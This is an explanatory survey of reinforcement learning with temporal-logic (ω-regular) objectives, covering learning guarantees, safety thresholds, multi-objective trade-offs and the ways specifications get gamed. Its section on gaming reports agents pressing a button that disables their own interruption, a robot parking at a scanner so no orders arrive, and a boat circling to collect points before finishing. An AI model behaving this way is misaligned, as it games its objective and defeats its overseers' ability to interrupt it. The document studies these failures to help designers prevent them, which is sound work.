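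A list of the possible transitions, without probabilities, would solve the two-door problem because it shows where each door leads. The list isn't always enough, though. Suppose the left door leads to the drop-off with probability 2p and to the pit with probability p, and the right door has these probabilities reversed. The left door is better, with a 2/3 chance of eventually reaching the drop-off compared with 1/3 for the right, but the list is the same for both doors, so the learner again needs to know how long to wait. Fu and Topcu's early algorithm from 2014 therefore uses both the list and the time the environment takes to reach a steady state.

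Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs*, use a similar quantity, the ε-recurrence time T. This is roughly how long a finite run must be to show, with high probability, the behaviour that an infinite run would repeat for ever. The number of samples their algorithm needs is polynomial in T, 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. In the two-door example, T is about 3/p for ε = 0.05, because after that many pushes the chance that both doors are still shut falls below 5%. Their experiments suggest that the algorithm needs fewer samples than this polynomial bound.

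For reachability tasks, the designer can instead supply the expected conditional distance L, the average number of steps that a best policy takes to reach the goal on the runs that do reach it. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) uses it in games where an opponent tries to keep the player from the goal. Stopping every run after

H = 2(L + 1)/ε

steps lowers the probability of success by at most ε/2. If successful runs take L steps on average, no more than a fraction L/H of them can take longer than H. The task now has a deadline, and an ordinary PAC algorithm with tolerance ε/2 can solve it. For L = 20 and ε = 0.1, the horizon is 420 steps.

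L is probably the easiest of these numbers to defend. A warehouse designer may well know that a good route takes about 20 moves. A lower bound on every transition probability is harder to justify, because it implies that no rare event has been overlooked, and rare failures are often what the designer is worried about. If the bound is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds, and the designer may not be able to tell from the data.

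A weaker guarantee needs no deadline but lets the tolerance vary. Given a time budget, Ashok and colleagues' algorithm returns a policy and the smallest tolerance ε it can certify. Yang and colleagues point out that this ε can be 1, in which case the algorithm guarantees nothing about the policy.

### Guarantees in the limit

An algorithm can also keep improving its policy forever, with no bound on how long it takes to find a good one. It converges in the limit if, with probability 1, the satisfaction probabilities of its successive policies approach the highest possible value. Alur and colleagues listed as an open problem whether any algorithm converges in the limit for all LTL objectives.

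Le and colleagues solved the problem with an algorithm that works without prior knowledge of the transition probabilities. They first use their reward machine to convert the objective into limit-average rewards. The learner then approximately solves a sequence of discounted problems with γ increasing toward 1. Discounted problems have PAC guarantees, and once γ is above the environment's Blackwell discount factor, the best policy for the discounted return is also best for the limit-average reward.

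Palasamudram and colleagues work directly with reachability, which is enough in principle because every ω-regular objective reduces to it. Their algorithm runs in stages. At stage k, it assumes that no possible transition has a probability below 1/2ᵏ, and it aims for a tolerance and a failure probability of 1/2ᵏ as well. Each stage proceeds as follows:

- Simulate many runs and count the transitions.
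- Merge each apparent end component into a single state. Otherwise an upper bound of 1 could sustain itself for ever in a region where the robot can circle.
- Compute a lower and an upper bound on the highest satisfaction probability. The lower bound treats all the probability that the data leave unaccounted for as failure, and the upper bound treats it as success.
- Output the best policy for the model learned so far.

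The guess for the smallest probability starts too high, but repeated halving eventually makes it low enough. From then on, the policy at stage k is within 1/2ᵏ of the best with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ. Once this tolerance is smaller than the gap between the best and next-best satisfaction probabilities (the same gap as in the sink method's threshold), any policy within the tolerance must be optimal. The remaining failure probabilities have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability 1, only finitely many stages fail and the algorithm eventually outputs only optimal policies.

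If the smallest transition probability is 0.01 and the gap is 0.1, stage 7 is late enough, since 1/2⁷ is about 0.008. The chance that the learner outputs a suboptimal policy at any stage from then on is at most 1/128 + 1/256 + …, or about 1.6%. In the worst case, the wait is much longer. For 60 states, four actions and probabilities in whole tenths, Palasamudram and colleagues' lower bound on the gap is about 10⁻⁶⁶¹, which is not reached until stage 2,195.

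The learner can't tell when the decisive stage has come, because that depends on the smallest probability and the gap, which it doesn't know. A better stopping rule wouldn't solve this. Suppose a third version of the two-door environment has both doors welded shut. A rule that always stops training eventually must stop there too, say after a million pushes. If p is one in a billion, the first million pushes almost always look the same in all three versions, so the rule almost always stops at the same point in each. In at least one of the two mirror-image versions, the resulting policy is therefore wrong about half the time.

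*Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2024) bounds regret, the total shortfall in success over all training episodes compared with an optimal policy. An algorithm is regret-free if this total grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so that the average shortfall per episode approaches zero. The paper starts with tasks of reaching a goal while avoiding bad states, and uses a deadline for each episode to separate fast episodes from slow ones.

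Palasamudram and colleagues consider being regret-free weaker than convergence because it allows infinitely many suboptimal policies. An algorithm that used a useless policy in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would fail about 100 times in 10,000 episodes and could still be regret-free. But regret includes failures during training, which convergence in the limit does not, and those failures matter if the robot learns on a real warehouse floor.

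### How quickly good policies appear

Palasamudram and colleagues tested their method on nine standard verification benchmarks, with ten trials on each. The policies reached their final quality at stage 2 in the median benchmark and at stage 7 in the slowest. On a model of philosophers sharing forks at a table, the learner had an optimal policy at stage 2, but the lower and upper bounds that provide evidence of this began to close only around stage 16.

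These experiments don't test the theorem directly. The theorem requires an "astronomically large" number of simulations, so the program uses far fewer and a rule of thumb for detecting loops. It also stops when its bounds no longer improve by much, which is a practical choice without a guarantee.

The algorithm stores an estimate for every combination of state, action and next state. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) reduces this to one value per state and action. Its method, Quasar, is undiscounted Q-learning. It fixes the value of goal states at 1 and of other final states at 0, and moves every other estimate towards the best estimate at the next state.

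Chang and Bansal assume that the agent can't circle forever outside the final states, so every run ends with probability 1. This rules out the false values that undiscounted Q-learning can settle on. Let T be the longest expected time to the end of a run, over all policies and starting states. An exact update of all the estimates then multiplies the error by at most 1 − 1/T, if the error in each state is measured relative to the longest expected time from that state. The factor 1 − 1/T thus replaces a discount factor, but the learner doesn't have to know T. With probability 1, the policy that picks the action with the highest estimate in each state eventually becomes exactly optimal and stays so.

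The two doors satisfy this assumption, with T = 1/p, so here too the learner can't tell when that point has come. The warehouse doesn't satisfy it, because the robot can drive around the floor indefinitely. Merging each end component into one state fixes that, but it requires finding the components, which Chang and Bansal did in advance for three of the nine benchmarks.

The table covers eight of the nine benchmarks. In its last two columns, the figures from Palasamudram and colleagues show when the policy settled, while those from Chang and Bansal show when the estimated probability came within 0.01 of the true value and stayed there. Chang and Bansal's figures are for a version of Quasar that replays each episode backwards.

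| Benchmark | States | Highest probability | Samples until policy settled (Palasamudram and colleagues) | Samples until estimate was accurate (Chang and Bansal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJ 3 | 7 | 1 | 55 | 5 |
| Rabin 3 | 27,766 | 1 | 453,868 | 7 |
| IJ 10 | 1,023 | 1 | 822,547 | 68 |
| Consensus 2 | 272 | 1 | 397,467 | 100 |
| Firewire | 623 | 1 | 3,377,329 | 215 |
| Pacman | 498 | 0.55 | 9,950,147 | about 10,000 |
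| Zeroconf | 670 | 0.00002 | 11,732 | 1 |
| CSMA 2-2 | 1,038 | 0.5 | 569,282,328 | about 10 million |

Where the highest probability is 1, Quasar's speed is partly an artefact of how it updates its estimates. The first update replaces an estimate with the value at the next state, so replaying one successful episode backwards sets every estimate along its path to 1, which is correct in these cases. On Zeroconf, the initial estimate of 0 is already within 0.01 of the answer. Pacman and CSMA are more informative tests, and Quasar needed thousands to millions of samples on them.

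Chang and Bansal also ran Palasamudram and colleagues' program and report that it reached the same accuracy on only two of the nine benchmarks within 36 hours. But they scored it by the midpoint of its two bounds rather than by its policies, which tend to become good much earlier. Their comparison therefore shows that Quasar estimates the probability of success faster, but not that it finds a good policy sooner.

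## How are safety limits traded against performance?

A satisfaction probability is also a single number, and a policy that maximises it can take large risks. Wagner and colleagues show this with a choice between two actions. Action a is always safe and reaches the target with probability 0.5. Action b enters an unsafe state with probability 0.4. If b reaches the target whenever it stays safe, it succeeds with probability 0.6, and the combined formula

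F target ∧ G ¬unsafe

favours b by 0.6 to 0.5. The formula treats an accident and a harmless failure to arrive as equally bad. The agent therefore accepts a 40% risk of an accident to raise its chance of success by ten percentage points.

### Putting a limit on the risk

Wagner and colleagues' remedy is to take safety out of the objective and make it a constraint with its own threshold. In the example, the agent maximises the probability of F target among policies that satisfy G ¬unsafe with probability at least 0.9. If it chooses b with probability x and a otherwise, then

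P(safe) = 1 − 0.4x and P(target) = 0.5 + 0.1x.

The constraint requires x ≤ 1/4. Since the probability of reaching the target rises with x, the best policy chooses b with probability 1/4. It is safe with probability 0.9 and reaches the target with probability 0.525.

A penalty can't produce this policy reliably. Suppose the agent gets 1 for reaching the target and loses λ for entering the unsafe state. Its expected reward is

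0.5 + (0.1 − 0.4λ)x.

The agent does best by always choosing b if λ is below 0.25, and by always choosing a if λ is above 0.25. At exactly 0.25, all values of x tie, so always choosing b, which breaks the limit, is as good as any other choice. A different target probability for b would move the break-even point but not remove the problem. This is a small case of Skalse and Abate's result that a Markov reward generally can't express a goal such as "as fast as possible, with expected damage below a threshold".

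### Tossing the coin only once

In Wagner and colleagues' second example, the best policy commits at the start to one of two behaviours. The same happens in the warehouse if the robot can wait safely at the base indefinitely. If it sets off, it reaches the drop-off with probability 0.6 and ends up among the forklifts with probability 0.4. It should maximise its chance of delivering while staying safe with probability at least 0.9.

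A robot that sets off with any fixed positive probability at each step, such as 0.01, will eventually set off with probability 1, so it is safe with probability only 0.6. A robot that never sets off is safe but delivers nothing. The solution is to choose once at random, setting off with probability 1/4 and otherwise waiting forever. The robot is then safe with probability 0.9 and delivers with probability 0.15. It has to remember its choice because the base looks the same at every step.

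Wagner and colleagues prove that the agent needs at most a mixture of two stationary policies, one of which it picks at random at the start and then keeps to. With a single constraint, each policy can be drawn as a point, with its probability of meeting the constraint on the horizontal axis and its probability of meeting the objective on the vertical axis. Mixing two policies gives the points on the line segment between them, and the achievable points form a polygon whose corners are stationary policies. The threshold is a vertical line through the polygon. The highest point on the permitted side is either a corner or a point on an edge, which is a mixture of the two stationary policies at its ends.

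To find the mixture, they use a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum of variables subject to linear conditions. Such a program can work with the largest end components of the product, those that no other end component contains. For each component C, a variable y records the probability that the run settles in C for good. For each action that can lead out of a component, a variable x records the expected number of times the agent takes it there. For every C,

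P(start in C) + expected arrivals in C = expected departures from C + y.

The probability of meeting the objective is the sum of y over the components where the agent can meet it. The same goes for the constraint, and a component where the agent can meet both counts towards both sums. For the waiting robot, with x for setting off and y for staying at the base, the program is to maximise 0.6x subject to

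x + y = 1 and y + 0.6x ≥ 0.9,

which gives x = 1/4 again.

*Planning for LTL with constraints* (2025) also uses a linear program, for a known model and for specifications that a finite stretch of behaviour can confirm. The optimal policy in that setting switches between stationary policies built for the separate specifications. Wagner and colleagues' learner isn't given a model, so it estimates one from samples and solves the program for the estimate. Its policy approaches the optimum in the limit. Yang and colleagues' impossibility result still applies, because a problem without a constraint is a special case, so no fixed number of samples can guarantee that the policy is close to optimal. The paper reports no experiments.

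### Two requirements, two incompatible loops

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* gives a faithful translation of objectives into rewards, which rewards the agent for keeping to a loop in which each state has only one permitted action. If a designer uses it to translate the objective and the constraint separately, the two loops can conflict.

In the three-cell corridor, suppose the objective is G F left and the constraint is G F right, with a threshold of 0.9. A robot that shuttles between the ends satisfies both with certainty. But no permitted loop contains both ends, because the robot would have to move left from the middle cell on some passes and right on others. The objective's reward machine gives reward for a loop that includes the left end, and the constraint's machine gives reward for one that includes the right end. Each machine stops giving reward once the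 robot leaves its loop, so at most one of them can give reward forever. If the constraint's reward has to average 0.9, the objective's can average at most 0.1. In the translated problem, a robot that picks one end at random and stays near it therefore scores higher than one that shuttles, even though shuttling fully satisfies the original objective and constraint.

Wagner and colleagues therefore translate the objective and constraint together into a problem with limit-average rewards and a constraint on one of them. They prove that optimal policies for the translated problem are also optimal for the original.

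### Weighing several specifications

*Multi-objective ω-Regular Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez et al., 2023) avoids such conflicts differently. It runs one automaton per specification and gives each a bit that records whether it has taken a marked transition recently. The agent decides when to "cash in", at which point it receives a weight for every bit that is set, and all the bits return to 0. The agent is scored on the average total weight it receives per cash-in, so cashing in more often doesn't help. The corridor robot can wait until it has visited both ends and then collect both weights. An extension of the sink method turns these weights into ordinary rewards.

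With suitable weights, the agent maximises a weighted sum of satisfaction probabilities. One example has two biased coins, which come up heads with probability 1/12 and 1/4 respectively. The agent may flip both coins up to four times or set both to heads. Its goals are that the first coin never shows heads and that the second eventually does. If the first goal has weight a and the second has weight 1 − a, the best choices are as follows.

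| Choice | First coin never heads | Second coin eventually heads | Best for a |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flips | 1 | 0 | above 0.75 |
| One flip | 0.917 | 0.250 | 0.71 to 0.75 |
| Two flips | 0.840 | 0.438 | 0.67 to 0.71 |
| Three flips | 0.770 | 0.578 | 0.62 to 0.67 |
| Four flips | 0.706 | 0.684 | 0.31 to 0.62 |
| Set both to heads | 0 | 1 | below 0.31 |

None of these choices is better than another on both goals. Together they form the Pareto curve, which shows how much of one goal the agent must give up to get more of the other. In general, no algorithm can compute such curves exactly in polynomial time, so Hahn and colleagues approximate them by training with many different weights.

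The table also shows that weights are a crude safety control. A tiny change in a around 0.31 moves the first probability from 0.706 to 0. A designer who wants that probability to be at least 0.9 has to mix one flip with two flips, choosing two about 22% of the time, which raises the second probability to 0.291. As with the penalty, a weight can at best make this mix tie with other policies.

The designer can rank the specifications instead of weighting them. Under this lexicographic preference, the agent maximises the probability of satisfying the first specification, then, among the policies that are best for the first, maximises the probability of satisfying the second, and so on. For a given environment, sufficiently unequal weights have the same effect.

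The order can matter a lot. In one of the paper's grids, a robot moves two cells with probability p and one cell otherwise, so it can't always avoid stopping on a dangerous cell. It has to patrol one of two pairs of fields forever, stay out of danger, and eventually reach a charger. The results for p = 0.5 are as follows.

| Priorities | Patrol | No danger | Charger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol, then safety, then charger | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
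| Safety, then patrol | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Patrol, then safety and charger with equal weight | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The outcome is more extreme on a smaller grid, where the robot can visit all four numbered fields infinitely often with probability 1 but risks stepping into danger on each round. When patrolling is ranked above safety, the probability of staying safe forever is 0. A strict ranking lets any gain in the higher-ranked specification, however small, outweigh any loss in the lower one. Ranking safety first suits a designer who would accept no accidents for the sake of speed, but ranking it second allows any loss of safety for a small gain in performance.

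### Specification first, reward second

Many tasks combine one specification with a quantity such as time or fuel. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2023), in *Omega-Regular Reward Machines*, add marked transitions to a reward machine. The agent's first priority is to maximise the probability of taking marked transitions infinitely often, and its second is to maximise the discounted reward. (Kazemi and colleagues use the same order of priorities with average reward.)

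Their example is a robot that patrols the four corner rooms of an office, with a live wire hanging in the corridor between rooms A and B. The robot can get from A to B through the other two rooms and then retrace its steps. It can also try to repair the wire, which opens a shorter loop but destroys the robot with probability 1/5. Rewarding each round with an ordinary reward machine can give the repair a higher return because the faster rounds make up for the risk, as in Hahn and colleagues' second counterexample to Sadigh and colleagues' method. Marking the transitions that complete a round makes the safe route better, because it completes infinitely many rounds with probability 1, compared with 0.8 for the risky route. The learned policy avoided the wire.

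The translation into ordinary rewards has two phases. In the first, the agent collects the task's rewards, and at each step it moves to the second phase with probability 1 − λ, where λ is the discount factor. The chance of still being in the first phase shrinks at the same rate as a discounted reward would. The second phase pays nothing except a prize f for reaching the sink that lies behind the marked transitions. The total is then close to

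discounted reward + f × satisfaction probability.

This is again a fixed exchange rate, but here a large enough f gives the intended result because the designer wants strict priority rather than a limit such as 0.9. The f required depends on the gap between the best and next-best satisfaction probabilities. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, λ is 0.99 and the gap is 0.1, an f of about 1,000 is enough. The learner doesn't know the gap, so this threshold also depends on unknown probabilities.

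Hahn and colleagues tested the method with Q-learning on nine tasks, whose products had between 6 and 1,254 states. Each task took less than three minutes. They set f between 10 and 500 and confirmed the learned values against exact ones computed from the model.

In *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints*, Zeitler, Miller and colleagues (2024) require the agent to satisfy the specification with probability 1 and, subject to that, maximise its discounted reward. For a pure safety specification, there is an optimal policy that always takes the same action in the same state. Other specifications may have no optimal policy. For example, suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 whenever it writes the letter a and nothing when it writes b, but has to write b infinitely often. It can always earn more by delaying the first b further.

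The agent can still get as close to the maximum reward as the designer wants. Zeitler and colleagues first remove every action that could lead to a state from which the specification no longer holds with probability 1. For k steps, the agent follows the policy that earns the most reward with the remaining actions, then it switches to one that satisfies the specification. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the discounted total is at most 100, and rewards after step 459 add less than 1, so k = 459 brings the agent within 1 of the maximum. They prove that an algorithm that knows the model can find these near-optimal policies in polynomial time. For unknown models, they convert the problem into ordinary rewards and train a neural network with proximal policy optimisation. This found near-optimal policies that met the constraints in tasks such as choosing between aircraft controllers and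 moving a satellite to a new orbit.

The delay can leave room for reward hacking. Hahn and colleagues suggest that an ω-regular reward machine could repair the CoastRunners game by requiring the boat to finish the race and treating the score as secondary. But this requirement has no deadline, so a near-optimal boat could circle in the lagoon for hundreds of steps, collect nearly all the discounted points available there, and only then head for the finish. To prevent this, the designer would also need a deadline or a reward for finishing early.

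In the choice between a and b, the different ways of stating the problem lead to these policies:

| What the designer states | Policy | P(target) | P(unsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One formula for target and safety | b | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| A penalty below 0.25 | b | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| A penalty above 0.25 | a | 0.5 | 0 |
| Safety with probability at least 0.9 | b in a quarter of runs | 0.525 | 0.1 |
| Safety first, or safety with probability 1 | a | 0.5 | 0 |

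### Who chooses the threshold, and who bears the risk?

A probability threshold is at least easier to interpret than the limits in most work on constrained reinforcement learning. Those limits usually cap an expected or discounted total of penalties, and Zeitler and colleagues point out that it is hard to work out which cap will keep the agent out of unsafe states. A discounted total also gives very little weight to late accidents, whereas an ω-regular constraint gives an accident full weight whenever it happens.

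Requiring safety with probability 1 avoids having to choose a risk limit, but only works where some policy can achieve it. If every useful route carries a small risk at each crossing, the only policy that satisfies the constraint may be to stay at the base, and sometimes no policy satisfies it. Someone then has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and Wagner and colleagues' method takes that number as an input. Because the limit is separate from the objective, a safety officer or regulator could set it while the warehouse's operator chooses the objective. A penalty hides both decisions in a single exchange rate between safety and performance.

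A threshold still implies an exchange rate between accidents and successes. In 1,000 runs, the mixed policy causes 100 accidents and reaches the target 25 more times than a policy that always chooses a, which is four accidents for every extra success. Few designers would knowingly accept this rate, but the optimiser uses up the whole risk allowance for any gain, however small. Solving the problem as a linear program gives the rate as the constraint's shadow price, here 0.25 successes per accident. Designers who think avoiding an accident is worth more than that should tighten the limit.

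How strict the limit is also depends on what counts as a run. If a run is one shift and shifts are independent, a 90% chance of safety per shift leaves less than a 10% chance of getting through 22 shifts without an accident. If a run is the robot's whole working life, the same 90% is far stricter.

Another difficulty with mixing policies is that the 0.9 is an average over the coin toss. Three quarters of the runs carry no risk, and the rest carry a 40% risk. Suppose a company installs the waiting robot in four warehouses, and the coin makes one of the robots set off. Before the toss, the forklift drivers in every warehouse faced a 10% risk. Afterwards, the drivers in one warehouse face a 40% risk, and the company can know which warehouse it is. The constraint still holds as Wagner and colleagues define it, but those drivers could fairly object that nobody would have approved their robot's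 policy on its own. Tossing a new coin for each of many separate tasks would spread the risk more evenly, but in the waiting example, a robot that keeps tossing the coin is certain to set off eventually.

A designer could require every policy in the mixture to meet the limit by itself. In the first example this rules out b, and the probability of reaching the target falls from 0.525 to 0.5, which seems a small loss. But the optimum can be much harder to compute without randomisation. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, notes that with deterministic policies, solving a problem with one constraint is NP-hard, as is even finding a policy that satisfies two constraints. McMahan gives a polynomial-time approximation for a broad class of constraints, but its policies may exceed the limits by a small amount ε. A designer who uses it would have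 to set a tighter safety limit to allow for this.

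## Can an ω-regular specification be gamed?

An ω-regular specification defines exactly which traces count as a success, but these may not be the ones the designer had in mind. An agent can then satisfy the specification with probability 1 and still do the task badly, which is reward hacking with a formula as the proxy. A model checker can detect an unfaithful translation of the formula into rewards, because the learned policy then fails the formula, but a policy that satisfies a wrong formula will pass the same check.

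### Avoiding the trigger

The requirement G(request → F delivered) is trivially satisfied if no order ever arrives. Suppose the warehouse receives orders through a scanner, and the robot can park in front of it so that nobody can place one. A robot that parks there before the first order satisfies the formula with probability 1 and never delivers anything. This policy can even score higher than delivering orders. If each trip carries a 1% risk of a permanent breakdown, a robot that keeps serving orders will eventually leave one open for ever, so it satisfies the formula with probability 0.

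Verification researchers call this vacuous satisfaction. It also occurs when a designer writes a specification as an implication, with assumptions about the environment on the left and guarantees about the system on the right. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) gives the example

(G F r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → X g),

where r is a request and g a grant. W is a weaker form of "until" that also holds if its right-hand side never happens. The assumptions are that requests never stop and that no request recurs before a grant. The system should then grant each request at the next step. If it never grants anything, a second request breaks one assumption and the lack of further requests breaks the other. The left side is false either way, so the whole formula is true.

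Existing tools find such loopholes without being directed to. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes two robots in a six-cell maze, each of which had to keep visiting two corners. The specification for one robot assumed that the other would keep visiting its own corners. From this specification, the tool slugs computed a strategy in which the robot moved into one of the other's corners and stayed there forever.

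Majumdar and colleagues fix this by requiring that, after any finite stretch of behaviour, the other robot can still complete its rounds. The two robots then take turns in the narrow middle of the maze. Because the requirement concerns what remains possible, no ω-regular objective can express it, so their algorithm has to enforce it separately.

In the warehouse, the designer can add G ¬blocking, but this rules out only the one trick the designer has thought of. If orders keep arriving at random whenever the scanner is free, adding G F request rules out every way of stopping orders permanently, but it still lets the robot block the scanner for all but a few minutes a year. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) describes a tool that helps designers find such loopholes in advance by showing them situations in which the system can succeed only by making the assumptions false.

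### Delay and indifference

The formula F delivered ("eventually delivered") allows any delay, and no finite run can refute it, so a tester can't tell a robot that will wait a year from one that will never deliver. Requiring delivery within a fixed number of steps would fix this but make the automaton larger.

A deadline tied to an event is cheaper. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, use the example of a philosopher who has to eat her ice cream before it melts. If *closing* marks the end of the warehouse's working day, then

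G(request → (¬closing U delivered))

requires a delivery before the next closing time after each order. The automaton needs only one more state than it does without a deadline.

A formula also leaves the agent free to choose among policies that satisfy it equally well. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, trained agents on FrozenLake, a grid with holes in the ice, using the formula

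F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset).

One route to the goal crosses a square labelled *act* and later one labelled *reset*. Another route of the same length avoids *act*, so the last clause holds vacuously. Bacchiani trained 50 agents with a plain reward for satisfying the formula and 50 with a shaped reward that also gave credit for progress towards it. Both rewards have the same optimal policies. On a vacuity scale from 0 to 1, agents trained with the plain reward scored 0.237 higher than comparable policies, while those trained with the shaped reward scored 0.165 lower. The training method thus influenced how often agents satisfied the clause vacuously, which the formula permits.

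Avoiding *act* may be harmless, but it doesn't show what the agent would do if it reached *act* by accident. Bacchiani recommends adding test scenarios that force the trigger. A designer who prefers one of the routes can specify that preference in another clause or in a second, lower-priority objective.

### Side effects

A formula restricts only what it mentions. In one of DeepMind's safety gridworlds, which Bacchiani also used, the agent may be interrupted on its way to the goal, but it can press a button that disables the interruption. If the specification is only F goal, pressing the button is the better policy because it makes reaching the goal more likely.

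Adding the clause G ¬button fixes this. Agents trained on the ordinary task reward pressed the button in 47 of 50 runs. Agents trained on F goal ∧ G ¬button never pressed it, in 50 runs with the plain reward and 50 with the shaped reward. They satisfied the specification with probability 0.5, which is the maximum because interrupted runs count as failures. Replacing F goal with F(goal ∨ interrupted) would remove this unfair penalty, but an agent could then succeed by getting itself interrupted.

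### False labels

A formula that matches the designer's intention can still fail if its labels are wrong. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen et al., 2024) describes a robot that has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, a task written F(gold ∧ F depot). The robot can't reliably tell gold from pyrite, and it gives one pyrite cell a 0.6 probability of containing gold. If the software counts anything above 0.5 as gold, digging there advances the automaton, which then accepts when the robot takes the pyrite to the depot.

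If the training reward comes from the same labels, the agent will learn to dig in that cell whenever it is closer than the real gold. A classifier's average error rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk. A classifier that mislabels only one cell in a hundred can still be wrong on every run, because the agent chooses where to dig.

Replacing the yes/no label with a probability isn't enough. If the software treats each dig in the pyrite cell as independent evidence, its belief that the robot has gold after five digs is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 0.99, even though it has made the same mistake five times. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example in which rereading one noisy label raises the belief in progress from 0.65 to 0.96.

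One repair, from Li and colleagues, is a model that predicts the automaton's state from the entire history, so it can learn that digging five times in one cell is no better than digging once. The model needs true rewards during training, so someone has to test the ore then, but not after deployment. Parac and colleagues' agent learns the reward machine itself from noisy labels and did about as well as agents given a handcrafted one, but it still needs correct information about whether each episode reached the goal.

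*Integrated Control and Active Perception in POMDPs for Temporal Logic Tasks* (2025) adds perception actions, which the agent can use to find out whether its run satisfied the formula. This helps when the agent knows it is uncertain, but not when a sensor gives a wrong reading with high confidence or when the agent gains from leaving the error in place.

### Can two specifications conflict like two rewards?

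Skalse and colleagues' theorem on hackable proxies relies on returns being linear in visit counts. Satisfaction probabilities have a similar property, which suggests the argument carries over to them. What follows is an inference from the theorem's proof, not a published result.

Let φ be the formula the designer wrote and ψ the one that would match the intention. Run a deterministic automaton for each of them in step with the environment. The end component E in which the run settles determines whether it satisfies φ and whether it satisfies ψ. If y(E) is the probability of settling in E, then

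P(φ) = Σ y(E) over the end components that accept φ,

and the same holds for ψ. We can treat "settle in E" as a final action that the agent takes at most once, which makes y(E) an expected visit count. Both satisfaction probabilities are then weighted sums of the same counts. If the agent may also choose between policies by tossing a coin at the start, the achievable counts form a convex region. On such a region, either one probability is constant, or the two rise and fall together in a fixed proportion, or some change of policy raises one and lowers the other.

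Suppose the designer writes F delivered but intends F delivered ∧ G ¬unsafe. The robot's battery sometimes runs out on the way, and half of the deliveries by the straight route enter the unsafe cell.

| Plan | P(intended formula) | P(written formula) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the detour | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Take the straight route | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Stay at base | 0 | 0 |

Both formulas rank the three plans in the same order. But a robot that takes the detour with probability 2/3 and otherwise stays at base scores 0.6 on both. Switching from this policy to the straight route raises the score on the written formula to 0.8 and lowers the score on the intended formula to 0.4.

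The argument assumes a finite environment with fixed transition probabilities, correct labels, and an agent that can randomise and remember the result. If the agent has only finitely many policies to choose from, the two formulas may never conflict, as can happen with two reward functions. The conflict may also be harmless in practice. In this example, the detour is best under both formulas, so the conflict matters only if the agent falls short of the best policy.

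Implication between formulas also gives a guarantee that an arbitrary pair of rewards lacks. If every trace that satisfies the written formula also satisfies the intended one, then P(intended) is at least P(written) under any policy. A written formula that is too strict can therefore make the task look impossible, but a policy that satisfies it with high probability also satisfies the intended formula with high probability. A formula that is too weak gives no such guarantee, so it matters whether people tend to write formulas that are too strict or too weak.

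### How well do people read and write formulas?

The research for *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) began after a talk on robot planning in which the speaker made a mistake while explaining LTL and nobody in the audience noticed. In the study, students and researchers translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and judged whether a given trace satisfied a formula. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues later gave similar tasks to other groups, some of whom worked with LTL on finite traces. The table shows the share of wrong answers, with the 2022 study in the top three rows.

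| Participants | Judging a trace | Reading a formula | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 students on a logic course | – | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had used LTL | – | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students on a later run of the course | – | 24% | 47% |
| 22 students on a course about autonomous agents | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| 18 students on the same course a year later | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| 24 respondents from a research symposium | 8% | 20% | 34% |
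| 31 beginners who had only a textbook | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| 24 students on the beginners' course, after a lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The questions differed between groups, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. But every group made more mistakes writing formulas than reading them, and designers have to write them. The questions were also short, with only three lights or three parts of a locomotive to describe, so real specifications may well be harder.

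In the 2022 study, the most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out a G. Without it, the delivery requirement becomes request → F delivered, which lets the robot ignore every order after the first step. Many other answers also placed too few restrictions on the trace. These mistakes are dangerous because an agent can score well on a formula that is too weak without doing the task.

The experiment in *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) was closer to a safety review. Its 62 participants saw a simple game of capture the flag and judged whether every plan that met a specification in signal temporal logic would win. For each of 30 specifications, they could answer that it was valid, that no plan could meet it, or that it allowed a losing plan. The average score was 45%. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%.

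The participants leaned towards approval. When a specification allowed a losing plan, they were wrong more often than right. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but the 13 most familiar with them were just as confident when they were wrong. Neither translating the symbols into English nor showing the formula as a decision tree made a significant difference to accuracy. The experiment used an unfamiliar game and low stakes, so the 45% may not apply to professional reviewers, but the result still counts against assuming that a formula is safe because people can read it. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that claimed temporal logic was interpretable, and none had tested this on anyone but its own authors.

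### Checking and repairing specifications

A vacuity check looks for clauses that played no part in a policy's success. To test the reset clause in FrozenLake, Bacchiani replaces *reset* with "false", which turns the clause into G ¬act. If a successful run also satisfies the new formula, the reset wasn't needed. A linear program then computes the lowest share of such runs that any policy with a similar satisfaction probability could have. The minimum in FrozenLake was 0, so the map didn't force agents to avoid *act*.

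Bacchiani proves that deleting a clause from a specification and retraining can be a misleading test of whether the clause influenced training. Any policy that satisfies the full formula with probability 1 is also optimal for the weaker formula left after the deletion, so a difference between the two trained agents may be due to chance. Bacchiani examined 4,526 parts of 173 published specifications, and only 631 of those parts passed a basic screen for whether such a test would be meaningful.

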